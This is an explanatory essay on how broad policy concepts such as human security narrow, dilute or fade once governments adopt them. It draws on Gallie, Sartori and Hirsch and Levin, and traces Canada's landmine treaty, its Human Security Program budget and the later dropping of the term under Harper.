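# How broad safety concepts narrow or fade when governments adopt them: human security and AI safety

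## What is an umbrella concept, and how can one tell that it has narrowed or faded?

An umbrella concept is a broad idea that people use loosely to group a diverse set of problems. This definition follows *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police* (Hirsch and Levin, 1999), which is about academic research, but governments and international bodies use such concepts too. Sustainability and human security are two examples. Since 1994, human security has grouped war, hunger, disease and many other problems under the protection of people rather than states, and governments have used it long enough for its standing to change several times. The separate problems that an umbrella concept covers are its components. Landmines, for instance, are a component of human security. Umbrella concepts tend to win wide support early on, and they often change once a government has to pay for them and account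 for the results.

A small example shows where the support comes from. Suppose the residents of a street vote on a motion asking the council to make the street safer. A mother is thinking of speeding cars, a shopkeeper of burglars, and a retired man of the broken paving that put him in hospital. All three are threats to safety, so nobody has been misled, and the motion passes with no votes against. A motion for speed bumps alone might not have won a majority. The residents disagree later, when the council can afford speed bumps or street lighting but not both, or when an official reporting on whether the street has become safer must choose between counting collisions and counting break-ins.

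Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe a similar bargain between science and the society that pays for it. The breadth of terms such as "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research" lets researchers promise enough to raise money for new fields, and the same promises put those fields under pressure to attend to the relevance of their work.

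### Contested concepts and stretched concepts

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) tries to explain why some disputes over a broad word never end. It describes concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless argument among their users about what that proper use is. Gallie's example is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points system, no official judges and no end to the season. The champions are the team that plays the game best. One team emphasizes speed, another direction, and others height, swerve or spin, though every team needs some of each. Each team's supporters call it the true champions, and they argue both about who is playing best and about what playing best means.

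Gallie set seven conditions for a contested concept. First, it must be appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to credit somebody with a valued achievement. Second, the achievement must be internally complex. Third, people must be able to describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently. Fourth, the concept must be open, so that changing circumstances can modify it in ways nobody could specify in advance. Fifth, its users must know that others contest their use and have some appreciation of the other side's criteria. Gallie conceded that these five conditions do not distinguish a contested concept from a confusion in which people use one word for two different things. He therefore added a sixth condition, that all the parties acknowledge a common exemplar, an original model whose practice they are trying to continue, and a seventh, that their competition plausibly helps to sustain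 or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people take it to mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove its government, some that citizens of any race, creed or sex can rise to political leadership, and some that citizens take a continuous part in political life at every level. Gallie thought that all of them claim descent from one long tradition of revolt and reform against inequality. Social justice interested him because the term, as commonly used, seemed to have only two descriptions: that individuals receive what they merit, or that people cooperate and distribute the product so that everyone who cooperates can live a worthwhile life.

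An umbrella concept need not be contested in this sense. The residents of the street are not arguing about what safety is, at least until the money runs short. They may not even know that their neighbours voted for something else, in which case Gallie's fifth condition fails. A list of dangers also has no obvious exemplar. Gallie considered the objection that his rival teams might only imagine they are all playing the same game, and that objection is stronger against an umbrella concept than against democracy. Karklina (2022), writing on human dignity, also urges care with the label "essentially contested", because scholars have applied it well beyond Gallie's original proposal and are tempted to use it partly because they then feel less pressure to supply a definition.

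Gallie hoped that people who recognized a concept as essentially contested would argue better, because they would see rival uses as a lasting source of useful criticism. He also considered that people who lose hope of converting their opponents might stop arguing and get rid of them instead. Governments can do something milder, since a ministry can end an argument over a word by writing its own definition into a budget, without persuading anyone.

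Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970) addresses a different problem, the loss of content as people apply a word to more things. Political scientists were then trying to compare governments across the whole world. There had been about 80 states in 1946, and Sartori guessed that there would soon be 150, many of them very unlike the Western countries whose experience had shaped the vocabulary of politics. His argument relies on a distinction from elementary logic between a word's extension, the class of things it applies to, and its intension, the properties a thing must have for the word to apply. Anyone who wants to widen the extension without losing precision has to remove properties from the intension.

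Sartori borrowed an example that shows how a concept can be broadened properly. "Civil service" makes sense only where there is a modern state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits nearly all of them. Each broader term covers more cases and gives the reader less information about any one of them, but the properties that remain are still precise. Mair (2008) says that we have to lighten our concepts if they are to travel farther, meaning that a concept must lose some properties to cover more cases. In what Sartori called conceptual stretching, a scholar extends a word to new cases without admitting which properties he has given up, and after a while nobody can tell which properties a case must have for the word to apply.

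Sartori tested a concept by asking what it excludes. Proponents of the "group theory" of politics made the group their basic unit but never said what was not a group, so the word applied to everything and no observation could show that it failed to apply. He allowed that such a word still has some use as a tag or a chapter heading. That may be enough for a campaign seeking allies, but it serves an official badly. If a council's idea of a safe street expands to include loneliness, unemployment and poor diet, an official can no longer refuse a request for money on the ground that it has nothing to do with safety.

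Sartori was writing about scholars' categories, and his rule needs a qualification when applied to policy. Breadth and vagueness are separate faults. A council could define safety with an exact list of twelve dangers, but the list would not show why those twelve belong together or how to rank them when the budget covers only three.

### The life cycle of an umbrella concept

Hirsch and Levin place breadth and dispute in a sequence, which they based on the history of "organizational effectiveness". The term refers to how well an organization does what it is supposed to do, and it was once at the forefront of organizational theory.

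The sequence begins with excitement, when someone groups previously separate ideas and points to a quality they share. *The Emergence of Circular Economy* (Blomsma and Brennan, 2017) describes a later case. Reuse, recycling and remanufacturing were familiar practices before anyone spoke of a circular economy. The new term drew attention to their shared capacity to prolong the productive life of resources, and so let people name and discuss them together.

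The next stage is the validity challenge, when researchers try to apply the concept and find that they have several definitions, different indicators and too few tools. Hirsch and Levin call those who defend the broad view "umbrella advocates" and their critics, who favour a narrower one, the "validity police". They see the conflict between the two groups as the main driver of the cycle. The critics could make their complaint about the street too. If collisions have fallen and break-ins have risen, someone who cannot say whether the street has become safer has reason to doubt that "safety" names one measurable thing.

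In the next stage, which Hirsch and Levin call "tidying up with typologies", scholars sort the competing meanings into types. A typology may rescue the concept by showing how its parts fit together, or it may show that each part is useful on its own, which leaves little need for the common name. Organizational effectiveness collapsed as a concept in the last stage. Other concepts may become coherent if researchers resolve the theoretical problems, or researchers may agree to disagree and leave the concept in permanent dispute, which is roughly the condition Gallie described.

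The model comes down to five propositions:

1. Umbrella concepts arise most often in academic fields that lack a theoretical consensus.
2. Every umbrella concept will sooner or later face a serious challenge to its validity.
3. A concept under challenge may become coherent, remain permanently controversial or collapse.
4. An umbrella concept has a shorter life than its components.
5. An umbrella concept is more vulnerable to such challenges when it lacks support from practitioners, the people who would use it outside the university.

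These claims differ in how much they rule out. The claim about endings rules out very little, since almost any concept will end up settled, still disputed or dropped. The claim that components outlive their umbrella and the claim about practitioners are much easier to disprove. Governments are about as powerful as practitioners get, so official adoption should protect a concept. The case of human security will test that expectation.

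Hirsch and Levin base their account of the collapse on the fact that the study of organizational effectiveness had declined while research on its component elements continued to thrive. The common name had fallen out of favour, but the continued research is evidence against the simple explanation that researchers had lost interest in the whole subject.

It is weaker evidence about causes. A term can decline because critics refuted it or because it went out of fashion, and the parts might thrive in either case. Many of the people writing on the elements may never have thought of their work as part of effectiveness. If so, they would have carried on whatever happened to the umbrella. Hirsch and Levin also report some evidence that studies of organizational "performance", a nearly identical idea, arose to replace those of effectiveness. If they are right, the apparent collapse was partly a change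 of name.

The model also rests on one case, a concept that two scholars chose because it had risen and fallen. Such a case can suggest a model, but it can't show how often umbrella concepts fall. Blomsma and Brennan note that other writers have described social capital and resilience as umbrella concepts, which suggests that the definition is useful but doesn't test the predicted sequence. Their own history of the circular economy dates its emergence from 1985 onward and follows it only as far as the passage from excitement to challenge. Governments may also find it harder than university scholars to drop a term, because it may appear in a treaty, a budget line or the name of a staffed office.

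### Four signs and four outcomes

Adoption means that a government or an international body makes a concept part of its official policy, with a mandate, a budget or a text. After that, how often officials use the term is a poor guide to what has happened to the concept, because they can keep using it without acting on it. Four signs taken together are a better guide. The first is the label, meaning the use of the term in speeches and in the titles of strategies and offices. The second is the stated scope, the set of problems that the official definition covers, compared with the definition at the time of adoption. The third is resources, which include money, staff and binding obligations, since a legal duty can make people act just as a budget can. The fourth is whether work on the concept's components continues, even under another name, such as mine clearance in the case of human security.

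Different combinations of these signs mark four outcomes.

| Outcome | Label | Stated scope | Resources | Work on components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Stays in use | Covers fewer problems than before | May rise or fall | Goes on for the components that remain; may go on elsewhere for the rest |
| Fading | Drops out of official use | Lapses with the label | None under the old name | May stop or go on |
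| Dilution | Stays in use | Stays wide | Little money or obligation | Little that depends on the concept |
| Substitution | Gives way to another name, for some components or for all | May carry over whole or in part | Come under the new name | Goes on under the new name |

Suppose the council responds to the residents with a Safer Street programme. If it later rewrites the programme to deal only with traffic, the concept has narrowed. If a new council removes the phrase from its documents, the concept has faded, even if workers still repair the paving. If the council reaffirms every year that safety covers traffic, burglary, paving and lighting but budgets almost nothing for any of them, it has diluted the concept. If the police pay for the lighting from a "crime prevention" fund, substitution has occurred.

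The outcomes can overlap. Fading describes what happens to a label and substitution describes where the work goes, so the two often occur together, and organizational effectiveness may be an example of both. Dilution can last for decades, during which the label appears in every document but almost nothing is done in its name. A council that keeps the wide definition but spends the whole budget on speed bumps is harder to classify. It has not officially narrowed the concept, since the text still covers burglars and paving, but its promise to address them is now diluted. This is visible only in how the council uses its resources, because the definition has not changed.

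A council may also shorten its list without retreating from its aims, for example by taking paving off once it has mended all of it. Work on the components may have nothing to do with the umbrella concept. The road crew was mending pavements before anybody proposed the motion, so if it is still mending them after the programme has ended, that does not show that the programme had a lasting effect. To credit the concept, one would have to find work that began, grew or changed direction because of it.

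## Why did human security begin so broad, and how did it split in two?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, brought the term "human security" into official language with its *Human Development Report 1994*. The report equated security with people rather than territories, and with development rather than arms. Until then, governments had mostly used "security" to mean the defence of the state. A country with quiet borders and a strong army counted as secure, even if its people were starving or its police tortured prisoners.

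Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, led the team that wrote the report, and UNDP's administrator called him its chief architect. The team's definition had two halves: safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden disruptions to daily life at home, at work or in the community. The team then sorted the threats under seven headings, which became the standard list of components:

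- economic security, meaning a reliable basic income;
- food security, meaning food that people can reach and afford;
- health security, meaning protection from disease and access to care;
- environmental security, meaning clean air and water and usable land;
- personal security, meaning safety from physical violence, whether by the state, criminals or relatives;
- community security, meaning the survival of cultures and languages and protection from ethnic conflict;
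- political security, meaning respect for human rights and freedom from state repression.

Haq's team did not claim that the list was complete, and it saw the seven components as linked. It wrote that a threat to one was likely to travel to the others "like an angry typhoon". For instance, a drought ruins a farmer's harvest and so his income. His underfed children fall ill more easily, and neighbouring groups may start to fight over the remaining wells.

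UNDP also used an older and simpler division between freedom from fear, meaning protection from violence, and freedom from want, meaning protection from poverty, hunger and disease. Franklin Roosevelt had named both among his four freedoms in 1941. UNDP argued that the United Nations had recognized both from the beginning, but that the idea of security had since come to focus more on freedom from fear.

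### What UNDP wanted from the breadth

Others had widened the idea of security before 1994. In the early 1980s, an international commission chaired by Olof Palme used the phrase "common security" to mean that nuclear rivals could be safe only together. At about the same time, Japanese policymakers took up "comprehensive security", which added matters such as energy and food supplies to military defence. Both ideas still aimed to protect the state, whereas human security focused on people. That focus also had precedents. Gasper (2010), in *The Idea of Human Security*, finds forerunners in the peace research of a generation earlier, and cites Emma Rothschild's argument that for centuries the word "security" applied only to individuals.

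The timing had a lot to do with money. The Cold War was over, military budgets were falling, and people were arguing about how to spend the savings, known as the peace dividend. UNDP wanted governments to put part of it into a global human security fund. It also proposed an Economic Security Council at the United Nations and a "20:20 compact", under which 20 percent of national budgets and 20 percent of foreign aid would go to human development. Haq's team addressed these proposals to the World Summit for Social Development, due to meet in Copenhagen in March 1995.

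A broad definition suited that purpose. Governments were used to spending heavily on whatever they regarded as security, so if hunger was a security problem, a food programme had a claim on the same money as a tank regiment. Had UNDP defined human security as protection from violence alone, armies and police forces could have claimed the dividend back. Howard-Hassmann (2012), in *Human Security*, writes that the word "security" was also meant to appeal to governments' self-interest, by persuading them that a state with insecure citizens is itself insecure and that misery abroad can affect them too, for example through uncontrolled migration.

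Haq also had intellectual aims. He had already tried to turn development economics towards the lives of ordinary people, and Gasper (2020) describes the 1994 report as his attempt to do the same for security and to connect the two subjects. Average income can rise for a decade while a single illness could still ruin a family. "Human development", the older idea in UNDP's reports, was mainly about what people are able to do and be, and human security added the risk that they could lose it.

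### The case against a concept that covers everything

Supporters of human security agreed that individuals were what mattered but disagreed about which threats to include. By 2010, Gasper could arrange their definitions from broadest to narrowest. The broadest covered threats to the human species as a whole. The next covered threats to individuals, then only severe threats to them, then only freedom from fear. The narrowest, by Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong, included only threats to physical survival from organized, intentional violence.

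Defenders of the narrow version had a good reason to think that even violence needed a new approach. Most theories of war dealt with wars between states, but according to the Human Security Report of 2005, more than 95 percent of armed conflicts were within states. Over the previous hundred years, governments had killed far more of their own people than foreign armies had. Defenders of the narrow version agreed with UNDP that "security" should not mean only the security of states, but they thought UNDP had broadened the term too far. Their version also turned attention back to political violence, although UNDP had hoped to move money away from the military agenda.

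Roland Paris, a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, made the best-known attack on the concept. In *Human Security* (2001), he called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and compared it with sustainable development, which everyone favours but few can define. His practical complaint was that the concept did not help policymakers choose among competing goals. For example, UNDP's list covers both mosquito nets and mine clearance, but it gives a minister who can pay for only one of them no basis for choosing.

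His complaint on behalf of researchers was that the broad definition made it hard to study cause and effect. To test whether poverty makes people less secure, a researcher has to be able to measure poverty and security separately. If security already includes having enough income, poverty reduces it by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

Paris also doubted that better drafting would solve the problem, because he thought the vagueness helped the people who used the term. It held together a coalition of governments, development agencies and campaigners who hoped for some of the attention and money that went to military security. Ranking the threats would have put some of their causes last.

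Paris also considered narrower definitions and found them arbitrary. A scholar who shortens the list of values has to explain why some belong on it and others don't, and Paris did not think anyone had done so convincingly. He proposed giving up human security as a guide to policy and keeping it as a label for a broad category of research. To show where that category would fit, he sorted all of security studies by whose security is threatened and by what kind of threat.

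| Whose security | Military threats | Military or non-military threats, or both |
|---|---|---|
| States | National security | Redefined security, such as environmental or economic security |
| Societies, groups and individuals | Intrastate security, such as civil war and ethnic conflict | Human security |

Paris's table gives the label "human security" to the wide category. It puts most of what the narrow version covers, such as civil war and the killing of civilians, under "intrastate security". The table therefore doesn't really support counting Paris on the narrow side, as people often do. He objected to using a broad concept to guide decisions, but not to using one as a heading, which is roughly the use Sartori left for words that exclude nothing.

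Howard-Hassmann objects to the broad version on the basis of human rights law. She thinks human security is valuable when it identifies new threats, victims, duties or ways of dealing with threats between states, as the narrow version often does. The broad version mostly repeats existing rights. International treaties cover food, health, education and freedom from torture, and a state that has ratified them may not choose which rights to respect. She argues that if officials treat these matters as parts of human security, they may turn obligations into policy choices. A citizen tortured by the police can demand his rights, but he cannot demand that his government give "political security" a higher priority.

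Howard-Hassmann presents this only as a warning about what might happen, but it complicates the demand for priorities. Paris faulted the concept because it did not help officials rank their goals, whereas Howard-Hassmann fears that officials will use it to rank things that the law forbids them to trade off. The two complaints are compatible, since a government can decide which clinics to fund first even though it has no right to torture anyone.

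Other critics worry about the word "security" itself. *Human Security* (Newman, 2016) discusses the fear that calling a problem a security issue takes it out of ordinary politics and justifies emergency measures that harm civil liberties. Defenders answer that these problems need the urgency because governments have neglected them for so long. The fear seems better founded for some components of human security than for others. A government that treats an epidemic as a security threat might close borders or detain people, but it is harder to see what emergency powers it would take against illiteracy.

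### The replies from the broad side

The simplest reply to the narrow version is that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. The Human Security Report, which adopted the narrow version, set out this argument without disputing the figures. If the purpose is to protect individuals, it seems odd to exclude most of what kills them, since a mother who loses a child to measles is no better off because nobody intended the death.

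The numbers are a good reason to spend a great deal of money on disease, but not to put it under the same concept as war. A health ministry can fight measles without calling it a security threat. To justify using one name for both, supporters of the broad concept need their other argument, that the threats are linked and governments miss the links when they treat each threat alone.

Gasper cites a 2003 World Bank study by Paul Collier and colleagues, which analysed 52 major civil wars between 1960 and 1999 and found that violent conflict correlated strongly with poverty and low growth. Fighting also causes poverty and illness by closing clinics and driving farmers off their land, and a person may die of cholera in a village no soldier ever reached. A definition that counts only violent deaths can therefore miss much of the harm that war does.

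But Collier's finding also supports Paris's argument. His team could establish a correlation between poverty and war only because it measured the two separately. If it had combined them into a single measure of human security, it could not have tested whether they were correlated. The best version of the reply therefore concedes that scholars need separate measures for the components, but holds that they can use "human security" as a reminder to look for connections between them. That is close to Paris's own proposal, although he expected the term to be much less useful in policymaking.

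MacFarlane and Khong defended their narrow definition partly by saying it gave the concept "analytical traction". Gasper answers that they confuse what is convenient for policy in the short term with analytical power. Their definition requires intentional violence, for example, so it excludes climate change, which nobody causes in order to harm anyone. He is right that an exact boundary can still be in the wrong place. But the minister still needs a way to compare mosquito nets with mines, and his reply doesn't give her one.

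### Two ways to count

Both sides eventually had to say what they would measure. The Human Security Centre at the University of British Columbia, which produced the 2005 report, counted violence. It acknowledged that the broad view had many adherents and called the two approaches complementary. It chose the narrow one partly because several annual reports already covered poverty, disease and environmental damage, while none mapped violence around the world as thoroughly. It also argued that a concept grouping genocide with affronts to dignity "may be useful for advocacy" but has limited use in analysing policy, and observed that UNDP's broad version had rarely guided research programmes.

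The practical reason is a good one for choosing what to publish, but it has no bearing on what human security means. If someone had already been publishing a yearly survey of violence, the same reasoning would have favoured another subject. The narrow measure did, however, let the Centre report a clear result, which surprised many readers, that the number of armed conflicts had fallen by more than 40 percent since the early 1990s. Producing a comparable figure for all seven components together would have required deciding how much income makes up for how much repression.

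In *Rethinking Human Security*, King and Murray (2002) tried to keep the concept broad and still measure it. They defined human security as the number of years of future life a person can expect to spend outside "generalized poverty", which means falling below a minimum in any one important area of life. They suggested income, health, education, political freedom and democracy as the areas, and proposed minimums for most of them. The minimum income was 365 dollars a year, at 1985 prices and adjusted for purchasing power. The minimum for health was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), on which quadriplegia scores about 0.2. The minimum for education was five or six years of schooling, and for democracy it was the right to vote in at least one free and fair election that affects some important part of one's life.

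Their formula for one person is:

years of human security = ∫ [1 − P(t)] × S(t) × rᵗ dt, taken from now into the indefinite future

Here S(t) is the chance that a person is alive at time t, and P(t) is the chance that, if alive, the person is in generalized poverty. The factor r can give distant years less weight, and when r equals 1 all years count the same. To use invented numbers, if a woman has a 90 percent chance of being alive in ten years and, if alive, a 20 percent chance of being in generalized poverty, that year adds 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 of a year, to her total. A country's score is the average of these totals across everyone in the country.

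The design addresses several of the complaints against the broad version. Anyone who falls below any one minimum counts as being in generalized poverty, so nobody has to decide how many years of school are worth one vote. The index also separates causes from results. It treats war, epidemics, earthquakes and economic crises as risks that push people into generalized poverty or kill them, not as part of the definition, so a researcher can study how much each one matters.

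But this kind of index can rank countries quite differently from a count of violence. All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths per 100,000 people each year | 2 | 40 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 55 years | 70 years |
| Share of life in generalized poverty | 40% | 10% |
| Expected years outside generalized poverty | 33 | 63 |

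Country A is poor and peaceful, while Country B is fairly prosperous but has an insurgency in one province. Measured by violent deaths, A is much safer, since the rate in B is twenty times as high. But B does much better on King and Murray's index, with 63 years to A's 33.

The government of B would also have little reason to end its insurgency if it relied on the index. At 40 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly 2.8 percent of the population will die violently over a 70-year lifetime. If each of them loses 40 years of life, violence shortens the average life by a little over one year, so total peace would raise B's score only from 63 to about 64. Halving the share of life that people in A spend in generalized poverty would raise A's score from 33 to 44. A donor using the index would therefore send nearly all the money to A, rather than to B as the violence count would suggest.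 Paris, who had seen an earlier draft of King and Murray's paper, similarly objected that people could have a high level of "human security" while running a high risk of violent death, because violence was not one of the paper's areas.

The minimums can matter even more than the choice of areas. If B's government abolished free elections at every level and nobody expected them back, every citizen would fall below the minimum for democracy. B's score would drop from 63 years to zero, though nobody had become poorer or sicker. King and Murray expected at least some adults to pass this test in all but a few countries, because a free local election is enough. Still, zero is a strange score for a rich autocracy where most people would rather live than in A. King and Murray avoided weighing democracy against income only by counting a fall below either minimum as total failure.

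The Centre would agree with King and Murray on how many people in B had died violently and how many in A could not read. Their measures differ because they disagree about which facts should count towards security, and more data would not settle that.

### Admitting any threat that is bad enough

Some scholars tried to end the dispute by classifying threats by severity rather than cause. Under this threshold definition, a disease or famine counts as a threat if it does enough harm, and a minor act of violence does not. The Commission on Human Security, set up at Japan's initiative, used similar language in 2003 when it spoke of protecting the "vital core" of human lives from critical and pervasive threats.

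Gasper thinks that the narrow side overlooked this possibility. MacFarlane and Khong wanted to exclude health as a whole because they feared that including it would make it impossible to give priority to anything. With a threshold, a definition can include cholera and leave out hay fever, so there is no need to exclude whole subjects. Gasper distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A normative threshold is the least that a society considers acceptable, such as enough food to stay healthy. A causal threshold is a point beyond which things suddenly get worse, as when a run of bad harvests turns hardship into famine. A person can be below the normative threshold for years without any collapse, which is why Gasper counts chronic malnutrition as a lack of human security.

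This gives the broad version a much-needed way to exclude threats. It also lets the list vary by place, so malaria might qualify in Country A and the insurgency in Country B. The hard part is setting the threshold. Suppose a government admits any threat that kills more than 20 people per 100,000 each year. The insurgency in B would qualify, but so would heart disease in almost any country with an ageing population, though few people think of a heart attack at 85 as a security problem. The government could count only deaths before 70. Gasper describes a similar proposal by Robert Picciotto, who treats a life of about that length as a priority right because some fairly poor countries have achieved it. An age limit of 70 would exclude the heart attack at 85, but it would still admit road accidents and many cancers.

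Gasper concedes that minimum levels depend to some degree on the period and the society. Somebody therefore has to set them, and people who want their own problem on the list will argue for a level that includes it. A threshold also doesn't rank the threats that pass it. If malaria and landmines both qualify, the minister still has to choose between them, although her list is shorter. She could rank them by deaths, by years of life lost or by how much harm a given sum would prevent, but the definition doesn't specify which measure to use.

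Governments adopted human security without waiting for scholars to agree on a threshold. By the time the Commission reported in 2003, Canada had already built a foreign policy on freedom from fear, and Japan was paying for projects under the broad version.

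## How did Canada adopt the narrow version, and why did it drop the term?

Lloyd Axworthy was Canada's foreign minister from 1996 to 2000. By the second half of his term, human security had become the defining doctrine of Canadian foreign policy, according to *Should Canada revisit the Human Security Agenda?* (Small, 2016). Michael Small, a diplomat, directed the ministry's Peacebuilding and Human Security Division in those years, so he knew the policy firsthand but was also judging his own work.

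He gives several reasons why the idea caught on. Most wars of the 1990s were civil wars, and the risk of war between states had dropped sharply. Canada could largely leave the big military threats to its allies and work on problems that suited its modest means. Human security also gave one name to causes Canadians already supported, such as peacekeeping and human rights, and it attracted campaigners and other small and medium-sized states. Axworthy promoted it despite scepticism in his own department and resistance from the United States. It was also cheap, and an official or partner whom evaluators interviewed a few years later said it had "brought significant credit to Canada at a very modest price".

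### The landmine treaty

The best-known success, on anti-personnel mines, came before the department had published a definition of human security. These small charges explode when someone steps on or near them, and they can maim farmers and children for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s governments discussed them in disarmament talks that worked by consensus, so a single state could block a ban. When governments revised the existing rules in May 1996, they restricted the use of mines but did not ban them.

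That October, Axworthy closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Supporters drafted the treaty outside the usual forums, with help from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organizations. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December.

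Landmines were much easier to negotiate about than most of the threats on UNDP's list. The treaty covers mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so a government can tell which of its munitions are covered and count them. It also gives members specific duties. They may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time for the clearance. Most armies could manage without the mines, and some governments that thought theirs could not stayed out. The United States never joined because it wanted an exception for Korea and did not get one. Russia and China did not join either. A similar treaty against economic insecurity would have required governments to agree on what counts as a reliable income and who must provide it.

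Small lists the treaty among the agenda's most striking successes, but he says that Canadians started by "letting practice inform theory". Canada signed the treaty more than a year before the department first set out the concept in full. The treaty therefore helped make human security credible, but it is harder to show that the concept led to the treaty.

### The definition and the Network

The department published that statement in the spring of 1999 as the paper *Human Security: Safety for People in a Changing World*. It defined human security as safety from violent and non-violent threats. It also argued that national security was a means to the safety of the people inside a state, and that each depended on the other. A state that leaves its people unprotected loses legitimacy, and people are rarely safe where the state has collapsed. That year's Speech from the Throne, in which the Canadian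 government announced its programme, covered an even broader range of threats, including disease, environmental disasters and economic upheaval.

Canadian officials narrowed the concept when they turned it into a programme. In 2000 the Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade issued a blueprint called *Freedom from Fear*, and the department's working definition came to mention only violent threats to people's rights, safety or lives. The department's *Evaluation of the Human Security Program* (2003), which a consulting firm carried out, explains that the government had found UNDP's concept too broad and unwieldy for making foreign policy. The programme's designers had to resist some officials who wanted to include environmental threats, economic dislocation and natural disasters. Supporters of the tighter focus also wanted the department to work only in areas that Canada's existing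 aid agency, the Canadian International Development Agency (CIDA), and others did not cover.

In 1998 Canada also agreed with Norway to cooperate on human security. The partnership grew into the Human Security Network, whose foreign ministers first met in Bergen in 1999. By 2004 the Network had 12 member countries, and Canada chaired it. Canada's plans for that year covered human rights, small arms, landmines and children in war. Canada also wanted the Network to look at newer issues, including HIV/AIDS, even though the Canadian definition of human security had excluded disease.

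The Network was informal and had no treaty, so nobody had to formally decide to end it. Canada later stopped taking part. In the 2010s the remaining members were visible mainly through joint statements in United Nations debates, and the Network stopped being a centre of new diplomacy.

### Ten million dollars and 22 sub-priorities

The Human Security Program began in June 2000 with a budget of 10 million Canadian dollars a year for five years. It had five priorities, divided into 22 sub-priorities, and mostly funded small research, advocacy and training projects. Foreign Affairs Canada's *Summative Evaluation of the Human Security Program* (2004) gives the spending for each year.

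| Priority | Sub-priorities | Spending in 2000/01 | Spending in 2003/04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of civilians | 6 | $4.3 million | $2.0 million |
| Peace support operations | 3 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Conflict prevention | 4 | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Governance and accountability | 6 | $1.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Public safety | 3 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Research and communications | Outside the 22 | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
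| Total | 22 | $9.2 million | $10.4 million |

By August 2004 the department had approved 568 projects and paid out about $44 million, or roughly $77,000 per project, although 165 of the projects were still unfinished and some would have received more. Each sub-priority had received $2 million on average over a little more than four years, or about $450,000 a year. That money was supposed to support a worldwide Canadian policy on an issue such as corruption or the illegal drug trade.

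The program's database, which was slightly behind the accounts, shows that the department spent almost half of the money on five sub-priorities: cooperative conflict resolution, war-affected children, democratic governance, the deployment of experts and the International Criminal Court. Police in peace operations received $25,000 over four years. Landmines were on the original list of 22 but have no line in the database; the ministry had a separate unit for them with its own money.

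The 2004 evaluation found that an annual planning memo stressed a few priorities for the coming year, and that only a small number got real emphasis at any one time. It presented this as an answer to the criticism that the program was too broad. That is a fair answer about management, but because the department kept the whole list and chose from it each year, the official list was a poor guide to what Canada was doing. The charities applying for grants complained that they did not know what the priorities were.

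The 2003 evaluators had tried to get the list shortened. Most of the people they interviewed thought the 22 sub-priorities spread the program too thin, but only two would suggest one to drop. They chose landmines, because that work had other funding. Interviewees said some sub-priorities were there only to win support from other divisions of the ministry. Other interviewees defended the long list, arguing that a shorter one would have fewer supporters and leave the program exposed. When the evaluators recommended cutting the neglected items, the department replied that Cabinet had approved all 22 and that the department could not change them.

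Two interviewees thought the program had too much money. The peacebuilding fund that preceded it had only $3 million, so officials could turn down a weak proposal by saying they couldn't afford it. With $10 million, they needed a reason based on the concept, and they could rarely find one because the concept had 22 parts.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led Canada to move some of the money towards counter-terrorism. The public safety priority, which covered terrorism, organized crime and drugs, rose from 7 percent of spending in 2000/01 to 12 percent in 2003/04. The shift was noticeable but limited, since terrorism projects had received only about $1.3 million in total. The steep fall in spending on the protection of civilians is misleading, because a single conference on war-affected children cost $2.5 million in 2000/01. Without it, spending on that priority would have been slightly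 lower that year than in 2003/04.

It was harder to find out what the money had achieved. The most common products were conferences and consultations, followed by reports and manuals. When the department recorded who had benefited, it named government officials, policymakers and parliamentarians 245 times and civilians in countries in conflict or crisis 54 times. Although the policy put people before states, officials were often the intended audience because the program's purpose was to change how influential people thought about security. The consultants credited the program with helping to start the Special Court for Sierra Leone and the certification scheme that keeps "conflict diamonds" off the legitimate market.

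They also asked 60 rejected applicants what had happened to their projects, and 12 replied. Three quarters of those who replied had gone ahead without the grant, though most reported delays, a smaller project or the need to find a partner. With so few replies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the work would have happened whatever it was called.

Despite these problems, both firms that evaluated the program thought ending it would hurt Canada's standing, and the 2004 report advised the government to renew it and consider giving it more money.

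### How the term went out of use

The Conservatives under Stephen Harper won the election of January 2006. Small writes that the new government then shelved the terminology and slashed the funding, and that Canada was no longer visible as a promoter of the concept. He gives no figures for the cuts. He is a strong witness on the terminology because he was the assistant deputy minister responsible for human security under Harper from 2006 to 2008.

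The change took some time. In February 2007 the website of Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada still listed the five priorities, gave instructions for applying to the Human Security Program, and advertised new work on human security in cities. Two years later the department described its purpose differently, promising in its *2009-10 Report on Plans and Priorities* to advance the values of "freedom, democracy, human rights and the rule of law".

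In the summer of 2009, *Embassy*, an Ottawa foreign policy weekly, reported that the government was changing the words its diplomats used. A summary in Maclean's, *Canada's new language for the world*, listed "human security" and "good governance" among the phrases being dropped. An unnamed diplomat said, "Anything that smacks of the previous government is totally verboten." *Embassy* also reported that "child soldiers" had become "children in armed conflict", "international humanitarian law" had become "international law", and "gender equality" had become "equality of men and women".

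The foreign minister, Lawrence Cannon, did not deny the changes in language. Xtra's *Rights groups concerned about changes to foreign policy language* quotes him telling *Embassy* that they were mostly "semantics". In other cases, he said, the government would change the policies themselves to reflect Canada's values and what its voters had supported. He gave the example of the responsibility to protect, the doctrine on mass atrocities that had grown out of Canada's agenda. His department's spokesperson told Xtra that the policy remained the same.

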